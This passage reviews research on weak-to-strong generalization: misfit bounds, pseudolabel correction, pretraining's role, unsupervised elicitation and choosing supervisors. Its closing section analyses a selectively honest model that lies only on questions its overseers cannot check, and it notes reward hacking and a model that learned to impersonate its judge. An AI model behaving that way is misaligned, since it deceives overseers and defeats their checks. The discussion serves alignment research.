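A student that perfectly copied its weak supervisor, which theorists usually call the teacher, would be no more accurate than the teacher. The students in the December 2023 experiments could therefore only do better by sometimes disagreeing with their teachers. But disagreeing can just as easily make a student worse, so a theory has to explain why students disagree with their teachers' mistakes more often than with their teachers' correct answers. Burns and colleagues explained this only informally, saying that weak labels elicit knowledge a pretrained model already has. Since 2024, theorists have worked out several versions of this idea in mathematical detail.

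### The nearest point the student can reach

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) studies tasks whose answers are numbers, such as how soluble a molecule is. In the simplest case it covers, pretraining fixes the strong model's features and finetuning decides only how much weight each feature gets, so the student can compute only weighted sums of its features. Training picks the sum with the smallest average squared difference from the teacher's labels.

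An example with two questions shows how a student can outperform its teacher. Suppose the correct answer to both is 0, and the student's features only let it answer 0 to the second. Each model's pair of answers is a point in the plane, with the truth at (0,0) and the student limited to the horizontal axis. A teacher at (3,1) has a squared error of 3² + 1² = 10, summed over the two questions. The closest the student can get to this teacher is (3,0), where its squared error is 9.

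| Teacher | Teacher's error | Student | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,1) | 10 | (3,0) | 1 | 9 |
| (1,3) | 10 | (1,0) | 9 | 1 |
| (3,0) | 9 | (3,0) | 0 | 9 |

The misfit is the squared distance between student and teacher. In each row, the student's error equals the teacher's error minus the misfit. The teachers at (3,1) and (1,3) are equally inaccurate, but the student can copy most of the first teacher's error and very little of the second's. The student copies a teacher on the axis exactly, so it gains nothing. Burns and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale, where equally accurate labels with different mistakes produced very different students.

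Charikar and colleagues proved that, whenever the student can choose from a convex set that contains the truth,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The inequality follows from a triangle whose corners are the teacher, the student and the truth. By convexity, the student could move to any point on the line between it and the truth. If the angle at the student's corner were less than 90°, a small step along that line would bring the student closer to the teacher, which is impossible because it is already at the closest point. The angle is therefore at least 90°, so the square of the opposite side (the teacher's error) is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides (the misfit and the student's error). The same argument holds with more questions, which add more dimensions.

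The gain can also be larger than the misfit. If the student could only reach points between (0,0) and (2,0), training on the teacher at (3,1) would move it to (2,0), with a misfit of 2. The inequality guarantees an error of at most 8, and the actual error would be 4.

Charikar and colleagues found that the gain was close to the misfit on artificial data and followed the same trend for properties of molecules, essay scores and French reviews of public services. On one set of molecules, they compared eight teachers of different sizes. The students' errors ranged from 1.07 to 1.24, and each was 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the teacher's error minus the misfit. Even so, on two of the three sets of molecules, the teacher with the lowest value of error minus misfit had the best student. Calculating that value requires the teacher's true error, and therefore an answer key.

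### Conditions a real model may break

The truth has to be a function the student can represent. Suppose it is at (0,1) instead, and the student is still confined to the axis. The teacher at (3,1) now has an error of 9, and its student at (3,0) has an error of 10. The misfit is still 1, but it now comes from the student failing to learn something the teacher had right. When the student can almost represent the truth, Charikar and colleagues add a term to the inequality that grows with the square root of the distance between the truth and the student's best possible function. Another term accounts for the limited number of labels, and halving it takes 16 times as many labels.

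They also swapped the two models, so that the one with better features was the teacher. The misfit then matched the student's loss of accuracy. The same happened without a swap when they pretrained both models on very little data, because the larger model learned worse features than the smaller one. Developers can measure misfit without knowing the correct answers, but they can't tell from it whether the student has gained or lost accuracy.

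Convexity holds when developers train only the last layer of a network. It generally fails when they finetune the whole network, as Burns and colleagues did in most of their experiments, because a single network usually cannot compute the average of the outputs of two networks of its size. A student could then settle far from the truth even if it can reach the truth. For example, if the truth is (0,0) and the student can reach only (0,0) and (4,0), a student trained on a teacher at (3,1) would settle at (4,0), with an error of 16. Charikar and colleagues tried three non-convex sets by adding a nonlinear step after the last layer, and the student's gain over the teacher still tracked the misfit between them, but this is a much milder change than retraining a whole network.

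The original proof covers only squared error, but most of the labels in the 2023 experiments were categories. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy. The misfit then becomes a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The extended result guarantees that cross-entropy falls, which can happen without the student getting more answers right.

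For superhuman models, the most important requirement is that the student cannot fully reproduce the teacher's errors. A student that could reach every point in the plane would move to the teacher's position, so the misfit would be zero and the inequality would guarantee no improvement. A model that predicts its raters' judgements well is in roughly this situation, which raises the worry about imitation saliency again. The theorem guarantees a gain for a student that can represent the truth but cannot fully represent its teacher, and a more capable model may be able to represent both.

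### Similar cases that outweigh a wrong label

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied classification with teachers that leave some cases unlabelled. One of their teachers is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule perfectly from the same two words, but it then has no basis for classifying reviews that contain neither. A student that uses a pretrained network's representation of the text can correct some of the rule's wrong labels and also classify reviews that the rule skipped. Lang and colleagues call the first effect pseudolabel correction and the second coverage expansion.

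In this explanation, a student can correct its teacher's mistake by learning from similar cases that the teacher labels correctly. Suppose the teacher is a rule that labels film reviews positive if they say "incredible" and negative if they say "horrible". It wrongly labels "an incredible waste of time" positive, but correctly labels nine paraphrases that say "horrible" negative. A student that gives all ten reviews the same label must disagree with the rule either once or nine times. Training favours disagreeing once, so the student labels all ten negative and corrects the mistake.

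For this to work, the student must usually give similar cases, or neighbours, the same answer, which the researchers call robustness. Wrongly labelled cases must also have enough correctly labelled neighbours, which they call expansion. Earlier proofs of this kind assumed that the student almost never changed its answer between neighbours, but Lang and colleagues assume only that it gives most cases the same answer as most of their neighbours.

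Their formula applies to one true category at a time, such as all the reviews that really are negative. Let α be the share of them that the teacher gets wrong, and let *c* measure the expansion, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a perfectly robust student,

student's error ≤ disagreement with the teacher + α(1 − 1.5*c*)

If the teacher is wrong on 10% of these reviews, *c* is 0.8, and the student disagrees with the teacher on 8%, then the student is wrong on at most 8% − 2% = 6%. Without any expansion, the limit would be 18%, which is above the teacher's 10% and so wouldn't guarantee an improvement.

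Disagreement counts against the student in this formula, whereas misfit counted in its favour in Charikar and colleagues' inequality. The two results are compatible because Lang and colleagues' formula also covers students that disagree with the teacher unnecessarily. Charikar and colleagues assume that the student matches the teacher as closely as its features allow, so it disagrees only where those features prevent a match.

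The researchers tested the theory on reviews from the film site IMDb. Among the negative reviews it labelled, the rule was wrong on 11%, and the measured expansion was 0.85. The student was wrong on only 4% of them in the worst of five training runs. Among the positive reviews, the rule was wrong on 33% and the expansion was 0.50. The student did slightly worse there, with an error of 35%. A tighter version of the formula limited the student's error to 5% for negative reviews and 37% for positive ones, so the limit was below the rule's error only where the student improved. On reviews the rule had skipped, the student's worst error rates were 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The evidence comes from one small task, and the researchers could only estimate the expansion because calculating it exactly would take too long.

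The proof also requires the teacher to be right more than half the time within each true category, which is a demanding condition for a safety check. Suppose 50 of 1,000 programs contain a backdoor, and reviewers approve all 950 safe programs but catch only 20 of the dangerous ones. They judge 97% of the programs correctly but miss 60% of the backdoors, so the theorem does not apply to the dangerous programs, which matter most.

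The outcome also depends on which cases the student treats as similar. If reviewers trust tidy comments, they may approve a dangerous program with tidy comments and reject an untidy version of the same code. A student that treats the two versions as similar could learn from the rejection. But if the backdoor is too subtle for the reviewers to notice in any version, the student has no correctly labelled similar programs to learn from.

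### What pretraining contributes

The student's features, and which cases it treats as similar, come largely from pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked the effect through the pretraining of two openly available language models, using 154 checkpoints (saved versions) of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They turned each checkpoint into a student by freezing its weights and training only a linear layer on top to predict which replies people would prefer for being helpful or harmless. The training labels came from a smaller model, such as one with a billion parameters.

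Students built on the earliest checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia's, did not outperform their teachers. Student accuracy rose with later checkpoints, then levelled off and fluctuated. Yao and colleagues call this a phase transition, which suggests a sudden jump, although they describe the improvement as progressive.

They also trained linear probes on the checkpoints, using correct labels. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, probe accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in student performance and predicted it better than the usual measure of pretraining progress did. Some of this correlation was expected because the students were themselves linear classifiers on the same frozen networks. Still, it fits the idea that weak labels work once a concept is easy to read from the model's representations.

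The paper's mathematical model shows why the starting point matters. In the model, the correct concept is a direction that the student has to find in a space with many dimensions. A random starting direction is almost at right angles to the correct one. In 10,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically around 0.01, where 1 means a perfect match. A student that starts from a random direction makes almost no progress, even with correct labels, if the concept is hard enough and the number of examples is proportional to the number of dimensions.

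Yao and colleagues model pretraining as finding the direction in which unlabelled data vary most, which becomes the student's starting point. If this is close enough to the correct direction, training on the weak teacher's labels moves the student closer, until the teacher's bias stops the improvement. Their proof guarantees this only when the student starts within a small angle of the correct direction, with a limit between about 0.6° and 6.1° depending on the type of network. In simulations, students that started up to about 50° away also succeeded.

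Yao and colleagues call pretraining essential, but they acknowledge that other theorists have derived the effect without it in special settings, so their claim is best read as applying to language models. The checkpoint experiments also can't distinguish learning a general concept from pretraining leakage, since human writing contains much evidence about which replies people find helpful or harmless.

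In a proof for a two-layer network, also from May 2026, Awano and Suzuki assume that pretraining has narrowed down the correct direction for each of several tasks to a small region of the input space (a subspace). The strong model generates examples from one task's region, a weak model specialized in that task scores them, and the strong model trains on a transformed version of the scores. The number of examples it needs depends on the number of dimensions in the region, not in the whole input. In a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and a 128-dimensional region, the strong model's suitably initialized units for the task reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the correct direction, where 1 is perfect, and the units for another task kept their alignment.

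This is a clear case of elicitation, but it does not show a student correcting its teacher. The weak model must already be close to the correct direction, and the student is guaranteed only to match the weak model's error on the task. Awano and Suzuki say that the student surpasses its teacher because it learns the task while keeping other abilities that the teacher, a specialist, lacks. In the 2023 experiments, students outperformed their teachers on the same task the teachers had labelled. Raters who misjudge code would need the models they supervise to do the same.

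### A Bayesian student

A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a prior probability and updates it as data arrive. In EleutherAI's Bayesian description of weak-to-strong generalization, the labels are stronger evidence for the teacher's flawed rules than for the truth, but the student gives the truth a higher prior probability.

A few dozen labels can outweigh such a prior. Suppose a rater labels 90% of programs correctly. One hypothesis is that the labels are correct apart from random errors in 10% of cases, and another predicts every label this rater gives. On average, each label multiplies the odds in favour of the second hypothesis by about 1.4. Even if the first starts out a million times more probable, the second becomes more probable after about 43 labels. Burns and colleagues trained students on tens of thousands of labels in some experiments, and the students still did not copy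 their teachers perfectly.

*Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum (November 2025), suggests that a strong model may have no hypothesis that matches its teacher exactly. Suppose a weak model gives equal probability to a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. Sampling each flip separately from this model gives a mix of heads and tails, as a fair coin would. A strong model could have both hypotheses but none for a fair coin. The post compares this to emulating an old video game, which takes much more powerful hardware than the original console.

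One reader objected that a teacher undecided between the two coins would produce all heads or all tails, never a mixture, and the post calls sampling each flip separately a drastic simplification. A comment on the post adds that the coin model probably understates the role of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps. This could matter a great deal, because gradient descent does not compare every hypothesis the network could represent. The network may settle on one that is easy to reach from its pretrained weights, even if another fits the labels better.

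The post predicts that a strong enough student, given unlimited labels from a weak enough teacher, will end up copying the teacher. It proposes treating each label as limited evidence, for example by doubling the odds of an answer instead of treating it as certain, and capping the total influence of all labels. In the rater example, a cap of 1,000 to 1 would leave the truth much more probable. But developers would have trouble choosing the cap without an answer key, and a cap that is too low would keep the student from learning the task.

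The post does not claim that this would make superhuman performance more likely. If weak labels only bring out what the student learned in pretraining, the best examples in its pretraining data roughly limit how well it can perform, and going further would depend on how the network itself generalizes. Copying could also become easier if the pretraining data include a lot of text from the weaker models later used as teachers.

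### How natural the wanted concept has to be

The 2023 plan assumes that the desired concept will be natural to the model, a vague condition that later theories define precisely in different ways. Charikar and colleagues require that the student be able to compute the concept from its features. Lang and colleagues require that the concept stay the same across most cases the student treats as similar. In Yao and colleagues' theory, the concept must lie close to a direction the student already learned in pretraining.

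If a concept is natural in one of these senses and the teacher's mistakes are not, ordinary training on flawed labels should produce a student that outperforms its teacher. This helps explain the 2023 results and gives some support to the plan's third premise, that limited and mistaken labels can elicit a concept without teaching the mistakes. The checkpoint experiments add evidence that models learn usable concepts of helpfulness and harmlessness during pretraining, at least as people ordinarily judge these qualities.

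The theorems do not support the second premise, that a superhuman model will have the right concepts at all. They assume that the student can find the truth and derive what follows from that, so they cannot show that "safe to run" is a natural concept for a model that writes code nobody understands. They also treat the student as a function fitted to labels, which leaves out the possibility that a model gives the expected answers for reasons of its own.

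If a superhuman model can learn its raters' judgement as easily as the truth, training on their labels will teach it to reproduce that judgement, including their mistakes. Developers can look for early signs of this on questions with known answers by training one copy of a model on correct labels and another on people's labels, then checking how readily the second copy learns people's mistakes.

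## Later tests of what weak labels contribute

Theories of weak-to-strong generalization explain much of the student's advantage by its pretraining, which leaves open how much the supervisor's labels contribute. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by varying the source and quality of the labels, and finally by training students without a supervisor.

### Correct labels for easy questions

In 2024, EleutherAI replicated the original experiment with openly available models, and later groups built on its setup. Other researchers changed the supervision. In easy-to-hard generalization, people give correct labels, but only for questions they find easy, and hope the model applies the same concept to hard ones. Peter Hase and colleagues studied this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), as did Sun and colleagues the same year.

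A reviewer who cannot follow a million lines of code may still label short programs correctly, so this setup resembles human supervision in a way that training on a small model's labels does not. It also leaves no mistakes in the training data for the student to copy. But the student could still learn to be a human simulator, which would also answer the easy questions correctly.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a long jump of this kind in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They trained a linear probe on a language model's representations of simple true-or-false statements about which of two things is larger, then used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. They measured AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect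 probe scores 1. The probe scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, and 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version. The larger model may have a more general concept of truth, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Supervisors that know something else

Burns and colleagues explained the student's gain as elicitation, but a weak model may also know things that the student does not. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether this matters. They first needed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are:

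κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models choose the same answer. Expected agreement is how often they would agree, given their accuracies, if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on about 68 questions, 64 that both get right and 4 that both get wrong. If they actually agree on 80, κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

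The researchers then trained three students with 7 to 9 billion parameters under four supervisors with 1 to 3 billion. They used the confidence loss and 15 of the language tasks from the 2023 experiments. Students gained most on tasks where their mistakes had differed most from the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85 between κ and the gain. Some of this correlation reflects accuracy, since a student that starts far behind its supervisor has more to learn and also agrees with it less. Controlling for the accuracy gap weakened the correlation to −0.35, which is still unlikely to be due to chance.

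| Average over 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Strong ceiling | 86.3% |
| Questions that the supervisor or the ceiling model gets right | 89.2% |

On these averages, the students recovered about 46% of the gap (PGR). To separate elicitation from new knowledge, Goel and colleagues sorted the test questions by which models had answered them correctly. The trained student was right on 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, and it can't have learned those answers from the supervisor. It was also right on 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, which the researchers attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor.

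The 42.2% probably overstates the transfer. Two finetuning runs of the same model rarely produce identical mistakes, so a student trained on other labels would also get some of these questions right. Still, the result suggests that the strong ceiling is not a true upper limit, and that a supervisor can teach the student more than what the task is. People may have an advantage over small language models as supervisors, because their knowledge does not come from the same kind of training text.

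A second finding is less encouraging for supervision by AI. Goel and colleagues took 130 models from a public leaderboard, grouped them by accuracy on two sets of hard questions, and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models, the more their mistakes overlapped. If the trend continues, AI supervisors will have less to teach AI students and will overlook more of the same problems. The study is only indirect evidence about weak-to-strong training because it compares models of similar ability. All of the models date from early 2025 or before.

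Language models that grade answers also favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. The researchers found this in all nine judges they tried, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only 67% from a Llama model that scored ten percentage points higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions. A student trained on such verdicts would be rewarded most reliably for the mistakes it shares with its judge.

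### Labels without a supervisor

In June 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, including Collin Burns and Jan Leike, removed the supervisor in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label a set of examples so that the labels fit together. They describe it as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak supervision.

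ICM gives each complete set of labels, *D*, a score:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

The first term, P(D), measures mutual predictability. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each example's label, given all the other examples and their labels. It is high when a single concept explains the whole set. The second term, I(D), counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both marked correct. Without this term, a set in which every label is "true" could score well, because each label would be easy to predict from the rest. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

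A set of 2,000 yes-or-no examples has far too many possible labellings to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks an example, labelled or not, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in the light of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it switches to the consistent combination of labels with the highest score.
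4. It keeps the new labels if the total score rises. If the score falls, it keeps them only with some probability, which is smaller for larger drops and shrinks as the search goes on.

The search repeats the last three steps until it has labelled every example, and developers can then finetune the model on those labels. The search can correct early mistakes because it can revisit examples it has already labelled. Even when the researchers made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy on one task fell only moderately.

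The table gives the accuracy of Llama models finetuned or prompted with ICM's labels and with labels from outside.

| Task | Outside labels | Accuracy with outside labels | Accuracy with ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (is this solution to a maths problem correct?) | Correct labels | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA (is this answer true or a common misconception?) | Correct labels | 92.0% | 90.9% |
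| Alpaca (which reply is more helpful and harmless?) | One human rater | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Blog posts (which author is a man?) | Correct labels | 80.5% | 79.7% |

The Alpaca test counted the majority verdict of four raters as correct, so ICM beat a single rater's labels at predicting what most raters would say. That is useful, but it does not require better judgement than people have. Of these tasks, the model clearly surpassed people only on the blog posts.

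Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested ICM on moral judgements, using four language models and three datasets, and found that it outperformed both plain pretrained models and chatbots. Moral judgement is a favourable case for ICM because human writing contains so much of it.

ICM cannot find a concept that is not salient to the model. To show this, the researchers built a dataset in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. A person who wanted poems about the sun would have had to say so or label some examples.

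### How little the labels need to contain

ICM's success could mean that its search finds something important, or that these tasks need hardly any information from labels. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried methods that need much less computation on the same four datasets. Adding a few randomly labeled examples to the prompt recovered 53–93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correct ones. On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled example came within one percentage point of the result with correct examples. Random labels don't indicate which answers are right, so most of the improvement must come from showing the model what kind of question and answer to expect.

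Random labels did not always work as well as correct ones. On GSM8K they raised accuracy to about 61%, compared with 68% for correct labels. Feeding the model's own predictions back into the prompt as labels, for two rounds, closed much of the gap. Finetuning on the model's first answers, with contradictions removed, also worked nearly as well as finetuning on correct labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA.

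Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with its published code, even after the original team confirmed the settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Someone with the correct labels could have stopped the search at the peak, but ICM is meant for people who don't have them. The team also found that the consistency rule leaked information about the labels in TruthfulQA. It showed which answers to a question shared a label, so the algorithm could use one obviously false answer to infer the labels of the others.

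Correct labels regained their advantage when there were more of them. GSM8K and Alpaca each have more than ten times as many labelled examples as the ICM experiments used. Finetuning on all of those examples raised accuracy by roughly another 10 percentage points, while the low-compute unsupervised methods mostly failed to improve or fell to 50–55%. Nobody had tested ICM on sets that large, so the evidence that it matches correct labels covers at most about 3,000 examples.

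An appendix to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained reward models on 5,000 pairs of replies, labelled either by ICM or by people to the standard used for Anthropic's commercial products. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, ICM labels gave slightly better results. With the more capable Claude 4 Sonnet, human labels gave better results on average, most clearly on two hard test sets where the reward model trained on them reached 66% accuracy and most other reward models were close to guessing. If supervision only elicited what a model had already learned, the stronger model should have depended less on human labels.

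These were careful labels on questions people can judge, so the comparison does not show what poor labels would add. The researchers expect unsupervised methods to perform best once models are broadly superhuman at the tasks. That is plausible, but the results shifted in the opposite direction from Haiku to Sonnet.

### Concepts more salient than the truth

In all four of these datasets, the wanted concept was about as salient as anything else in the text. Canavan and colleagues built datasets in which another concept was more salient. One used short political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each either true or false and from either the political left or right. Even when the prompt specified factual correctness, almost every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method produced labels that matched political leaning, the more salient concept, better than they matched correctness.

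In another test, a model had to choose the correct solution to a maths problem from two options, and a character in the prompt agreed with one of them at random. The character's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points and a different verb tense by less than 2, presumably because these features are less salient to models. The opinion was the most harmful distraction, and it also matters most for superhuman models, because a person's opinion is what a human simulator would report.

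When 99% or 100% of the training examples in the command-sequence task were safe, no method that learned from those examples scored above 0.75. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the researchers' own summary from March 2026, adds that results were already poor with balanced data because the methods picked up features such as the length of an answer. The methods were also often as confident about political opinions as about mathematics, and one classified every politically liberal answer as correct. Combining several predictors or adding labels for easy questions helped in only some cases.

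Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training, but they point out that it relies on similar confidence losses. The 2023 loss also assumed that half of each batch should count as "yes", which would be badly wrong if only one command sequence in a hundred were malicious.

Weak labels could help with salience, because even poor ones can distinguish between two candidate concepts. Suppose that, in a set of statements, being true is unrelated to fitting a party line, and a rater is right about 70% of them with no political pattern to the mistakes. The rater's labels match the truth 70% of the time and the party line 50% of the time, so a hundred labels are usually enough to tell which concept the rater means. Suppose instead that the rater is right whenever the truth and the party line agree, and follows the party line in 60% of the cases where they conflict. The rater is still right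 about 70% of the statements, but the labels match the party line 80% of the time, so training a student model on them would favor the party line over the truth.

A large model that fits its labels exactly will overfit. To avoid this, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* uses the pretrained model as a prior and favours the most coherent way of answering, meaning the one with the shortest description under that prior. Labels would then select the concept, and coherence would keep the student from learning the labels' quirks. This works only if the truth has a short description, but for a model trained on human writing, widely shared beliefs may have a shorter one.

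### Training against an elicited reward

The 2023 plan assumed either that elicited judgements would remain reliable under heavy optimization or that a little optimization would be enough. The first experiments did not test either assumption.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* did use an elicited reward model in training. The researchers finetuned Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 comparisons labelled by a version of ICM adapted to long texts, then used the resulting reward model to train an assistant for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The first was better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and code, and it learned chat up to 2.5 times as fast.

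This is the most direct support here for the robustness assumption, but the scores came from a third reward model, the one Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus. If an assistant had learned to exploit a weakness that all the reward models share, its score would have risen. The requests were also ordinary ones, of a kind that reward models have been trained on extensively. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where the researchers could check against correct answers, the model trained without a critic did learn to fool its weaker judge.

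Another test comes from research whose aim was to make models more capable. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) start from the cost of reinforcement learning on large models. They run it on a small model, where it is cheap, and transfer the improvement to a larger one. For a question *x* and an answer *y*, the transferred signal is

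Δ(y | x) = log π_after(y | x) − log π_before(y | x)

where π_before and π_after are the probabilities that the small model gives to the answer before and after its reinforcement learning. Δ is positive for answers that the training made more likely. If the small model had learned its task optimally, under the usual penalty for moving away from its starting point, Δ would equal the original reward apart from its scale and a constant for each question. The large model can therefore train on Δ as a reward.

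The researchers tested this on AIME, an American mathematics competition. A student with 7 billion parameters scored 56.7% on the 2024 problems before training, above the 51.3% scored by its 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. Training the student to match the teacher's own probabilities lowered its score to about 50%, while training it on Δ raised the score to 63.1%. The reinforcement learning took about 160 hours on 32 processors for the small model and 320 hours for the large one. The transfer added about 4 hours on 8 processors.

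The drop to 50% is relevant to imitation saliency. A student that learns from a limited number of labels may fail to copy its teacher, but this one received the teacher's probabilities at every step and copied its limitations too. The rest of the result is less relevant to alignment, because the weak teacher had learned from correct answers. It saved computing time but did not replace missing human judgement. Burns and colleagues wanted their line of research to be useful on present models, and it is useful here, but for making capable models cheaper to build rather than for aligning them.

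Δ also became unreliable under optimization, with a higher reward sometimes accompanying a lower score. When Feng and colleagues let a student write longer answers during training, it moved further in the direction that Δ favoured but scored 45.6% on AIME, compared with 48.8% for a student trained on shorter ones. They suggest that in long answers the student produces text that neither version of the teacher would write, so the difference between their two tiny probabilities means little. Penalizing the student for moving away from its starting point helped, but the best penalty strength differed between pairs of models, which the researchers could see because they had the correct answers.

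### Choosing supervisors

If supervisors differ in what they pass on, developers will want to choose good ones. *Accuracy Is Not Value* works out what they would need to know to do so when students compute weighted sums of fixed features. The paper covers several supervisors whose labels the developer can mix, while the misfit inequality covers only one.

Only the part of a supervisor's error that the student can reproduce harms the student. In one of the paper's examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers could arise if the supervisor's error consisted of a part of size 4 and a part of size 1, and the student's own limitations added 2. A student that filtered out the larger part would have an error of 1 + 2 = 3, and one that filtered out the smaller part would have an error of 4 + 2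 = 6. A developer who chose the supervisor with the smallest total error could therefore reject the one that would produce the better student.

The paper then proves that unlabelled data cannot settle the choice. It constructs two situations with the same questions, supervisors' answers and trained students, which differ only in the correct answers, which are unknown. Training on the first supervisor's labels increases the squared error by 1 in one situation and reduces it by 3 in the other. Any rule that decides whether the student has improved without using the correct answers must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations.

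A modest number of correct labels, which the paper calls anchors, can resolve this. In simulations, about 100 were enough to tell which supervisors would help when all of them raised the same uncertainty, even with 256 supervisors. When each raised a different one, the number needed grew from 175 for 2 supervisors to 749 for 256. However, randomly chosen anchors may miss rare kinds of question entirely, and the dangerous programs that a safety check is meant to find are likely to be rare.

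All the paper's experiments are synthetic, and its proofs do not cover finetuning a whole network. But the proofs do explain precisely why developers need some correct answers, even if they never train on them. For work that no person can judge, those answers would have to come from easier questions, on which the same supervisors may make quite different mistakes.

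## When the strong model is not trying to help

Correct answers to easier questions help developers only if the strong model treats harder questions the same way. A model with aims of its own might lie only where people cannot catch it. Burns and colleagues assumed that the model whose knowledge they wanted to elicit would have no such aims.

### Two models that fit the same labels

Suppose a supervisor has 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether programs are safe, and can check the answers to 600 of them. Leike's example of training a model to tell the truth, in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, has the same structure. An honest model reports what it knows on all 1,000 questions, while a selective model does so only on the 600 and gives whichever answers suit its own aims on the other 400.

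Both models match all 600 labels. Training changes a model where its answers differ from the labels, so it does not push the selective model toward becoming the honest one. The labels also give developers no evidence about which model they have. If they initially thought the model was 20 times as likely to be honest as selectively honest, the odds are still 20 to 1 after 600 correct answers, and would be after 6,000 more of the same kind.

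Better labels would help expose a human simulator, because it repeats the rater's mistakes. Suppose a new tool lets the supervisor check another 50 questions. A human simulator trained on the old labels would probably get some of them wrong. A selective model with information about the tool would answer those 50 honestly and keep lying on the remaining 350.

Even with a full answer key, PGR might not reveal the problem. If the selective model lies on 20 of 1,000 questions and answers the rest correctly, it scores 98%. With a weak supervisor at 80% and a strong ceiling at 100%, its PGR is 0.9, which would count as an excellent result.

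Developers could look for other evidence by investigating a random sample of the 400 questions, at great expense. If the model lies on 40 of them, 30 investigations have about a 96% chance of finding at least one lie. If it lies on only 4, the chance is about 27%. Honest models also make mistakes, so the developers would have to check whether the wrong answers served some common purpose. If the model could tell which questions nobody would ever be able to settle, it could lie only on those.

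Researchers could also look inside the network. A selective model has to determine whether the supervisor can check each question, and its answer has to depend on the result. An honest model may also represent what people can check, because it has learned a lot about people. Beyond finding this information in the network, researchers would therefore have to show that changing it changes the answers. Sam Marks posed a related problem in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, a post that the Alignment Forum's *Scalable Oversight* page lists as a model problem for interpretability.

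The model's training history also matters, because it affects how likely selective honesty was before anyone collected labels. Burns and colleagues relied mainly on evidence about training history.

### Base models and reinforcement learning

Burns and colleagues planned to first elicit knowledge from what they called a "capable but safe base model", then use that knowledge to build an aligned model, which could be an agent. The judgements about safety would come from a network that had learned to predict text and had never been rewarded for completing tasks. Such a network might still imitate a liar, since its training text contains many, but it would have no obvious reason to lie specifically on the questions its supervisor could not check.

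This argument is weaker for today's leading models, which get more of their ability from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Burns and colleagues anticipated that pretrained language models might stop being the dominant kind, and said they would update their setup if that happened. They also extended their assumption to "the equivalent in future paradigms", but their reason for the assumption is harder to extend.

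Suppose a model learns to find subtle backdoors during months of reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The base model it started from is safer to question but may not be able to find those backdoors. The trained model can find them, but developers can no longer argue that it has only learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high score, which may include planning over many steps and noticing what the grader checks. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, for example, a model trained under a weaker judge learned to impersonate the judge.

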